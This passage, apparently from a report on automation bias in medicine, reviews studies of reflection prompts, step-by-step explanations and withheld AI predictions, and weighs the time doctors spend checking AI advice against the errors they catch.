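Another approach is to make people pause after reading the advice. Ren (2026), in *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, tested this with 342 undergraduates at a Chinese university. All three groups answered reasoning questions, and two of them then discussed each question with ChatGPT before giving a final answer. One of those two groups also received a brief prompt to reflect on their thinking before answering.

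Students accepted wrong advice 62.4 per cent of the time without the prompt and 39.7 per cent with it. Ren reports that with the prompt, students became better at telling useful advice from misleading advice and did not simply reject everything the AI said. All the students had answered on their own before consulting ChatGPT, so answering first was evidently not enough to stop them accepting wrong advice. The prompt may have worked because it came when they were deciding whether to switch answers.

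This is the most promising result for a measure that doesn't stop people from using good advice, but the participants were not doctors, and the experiment took about 43 minutes. A doctor who sees the same prompt 30 times a day may start to click through it. A trial in a clinic would need to run for months to measure whether the effect lasts.

### Step-by-step reasoning

A doctor might catch an error more easily if the AI's answer included its reasoning. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each, with either no AI advice or advice from GPT-4 in one of three forms. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points compared with no AI. A diagnosis with little or no explanation made no significant difference, nor did a list of five possible diagnoses.

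Spitzer and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists to identify and correct its errors. But the prompt that produced the reasoning also produced better diagnoses. GPT-4 was right in 80 per cent of cases when it reasoned step by step, and in 75 per cent when it gave the plain answer. Radiologists were 7.2 percentage points more accurate with the step-by-step reasoning than with the plain answer. If they had followed all the advice, the better diagnoses alone would account for 5 of those points. Attaching different explanations to the same diagnoses would isolate the effect of the reasoning.

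Other research gives little reason to expect explanations to work reliably. The review by Jackson and colleagues included 13 studies that measured how explanations affected performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found that clinicians did worse. Heat maps did not restore hospital clinicians' accuracy after biased advice, and written explanations made laypeople follow wrong diagnoses more often.

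### Advice that the system withholds

Software that can detect doubtful advice could hide it instead of marking it. Simulations of this approach usually assume that doctors then decide as they would have without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, again using vignettes about patients with acute respiratory failure.

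The AI predicted separately whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or COPD, and the clinicians chose treatments. After three cases without AI, one group saw every prediction. The other group saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong predictions and a few of the right ones. The table covers only the conditions for which the software withheld a prediction or would have withheld one.

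| | Right treatment decisions | Treated patients who did not have the condition | Left untreated patients who had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Prediction shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Prediction withheld | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the predictions removed almost all the unnecessary treatment they had caused, but clinicians still missed as many patients who needed treatment as they did when the predictions were shown. They may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the disease was absent, even though they had all confirmed in advance that it was not. Or the predictions still on the screen may have drawn their attention to the other diseases. Jabbour and colleagues warn that undertreatment may be the more dangerous error in respiratory failure.

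A real system would probably do worse, because the researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to decide what to hide. A real system would have to estimate which predictions were wrong, and would miss some. The rate of missed treatment rose by only 2 points among clinicians who had used decision support before, compared with 13 points among those who had not. But the experienced users were also older and more often physicians, so their experience with AI may not explain the difference.

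A chatbot that declines to answer a question at all might cause less trouble, because the doctor then has no partial list of diseases to be distracted by. Bondi and colleagues found that withholding the AI's entire answer reduced the harm from its errors in a wildlife conservation task.

### The cost of checking

Every measure that relies on doctors to check AI advice uses some of the time the AI was supposed to save. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who answered first took about a minute longer per case than the other group, or a minute and a half longer excluding those who did not follow the instructions. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) points out that clinicians may review AI output less carefully so that the tool lightens their work as intended.

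Checking AI answers can quickly use up the time they save. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a task takes a doctor ten minutes alone and four with an AI answer. Suppose also that five answers in 100 are wrong, and that a full check always finds the error but takes another seven minutes.

| Which of the 100 answers the doctor checks | Errors caught | Time saved compared with working alone |
|---|---|---|
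| None | 0 | 600 minutes |
| 20 at random | 1 on average | 460 minutes |
| 20 flagged answers, including four of the five wrong ones | 4 | 460 minutes |
| All | 5 | None (100 minutes lost) |

At best, a general warning persuades doctors to check more answers, more or less at random. A description of where the tool fails, or a traffic light that works, shows them which answers to check, so they catch more errors in the same time. They also keep using most of the good advice, whereas disclaimers and hedged wording, if they have any effect, tend to make doctors less willing to accept advice whether it is right or wrong. Reflection prompts might also help doctors single out wrong advice, and they take only a few moments per answer.

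The other way to save time is to make each check quicker. Blanchard and colleagues found that features that do this, such as links to sources, had more reliable effects than explanations alone. But *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* found that doctors were more likely to give up a right answer when a citation seemed to support the wrong one. A source saves time safely only if the doctor reads enough of it to see whether it supports the answer.

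Doctors under pressure may not have that time. In one study that Jackson and colleagues describe, a time limit made clinicians' diagnoses worse, but relying on an AI system made up for the loss. Checking every answer in full would remove that benefit. Checking only the flagged answers would keep it, but in the example, one of the 100 answers is wrong and not flagged. A doctor who depends on the flags is unlikely to look for it.
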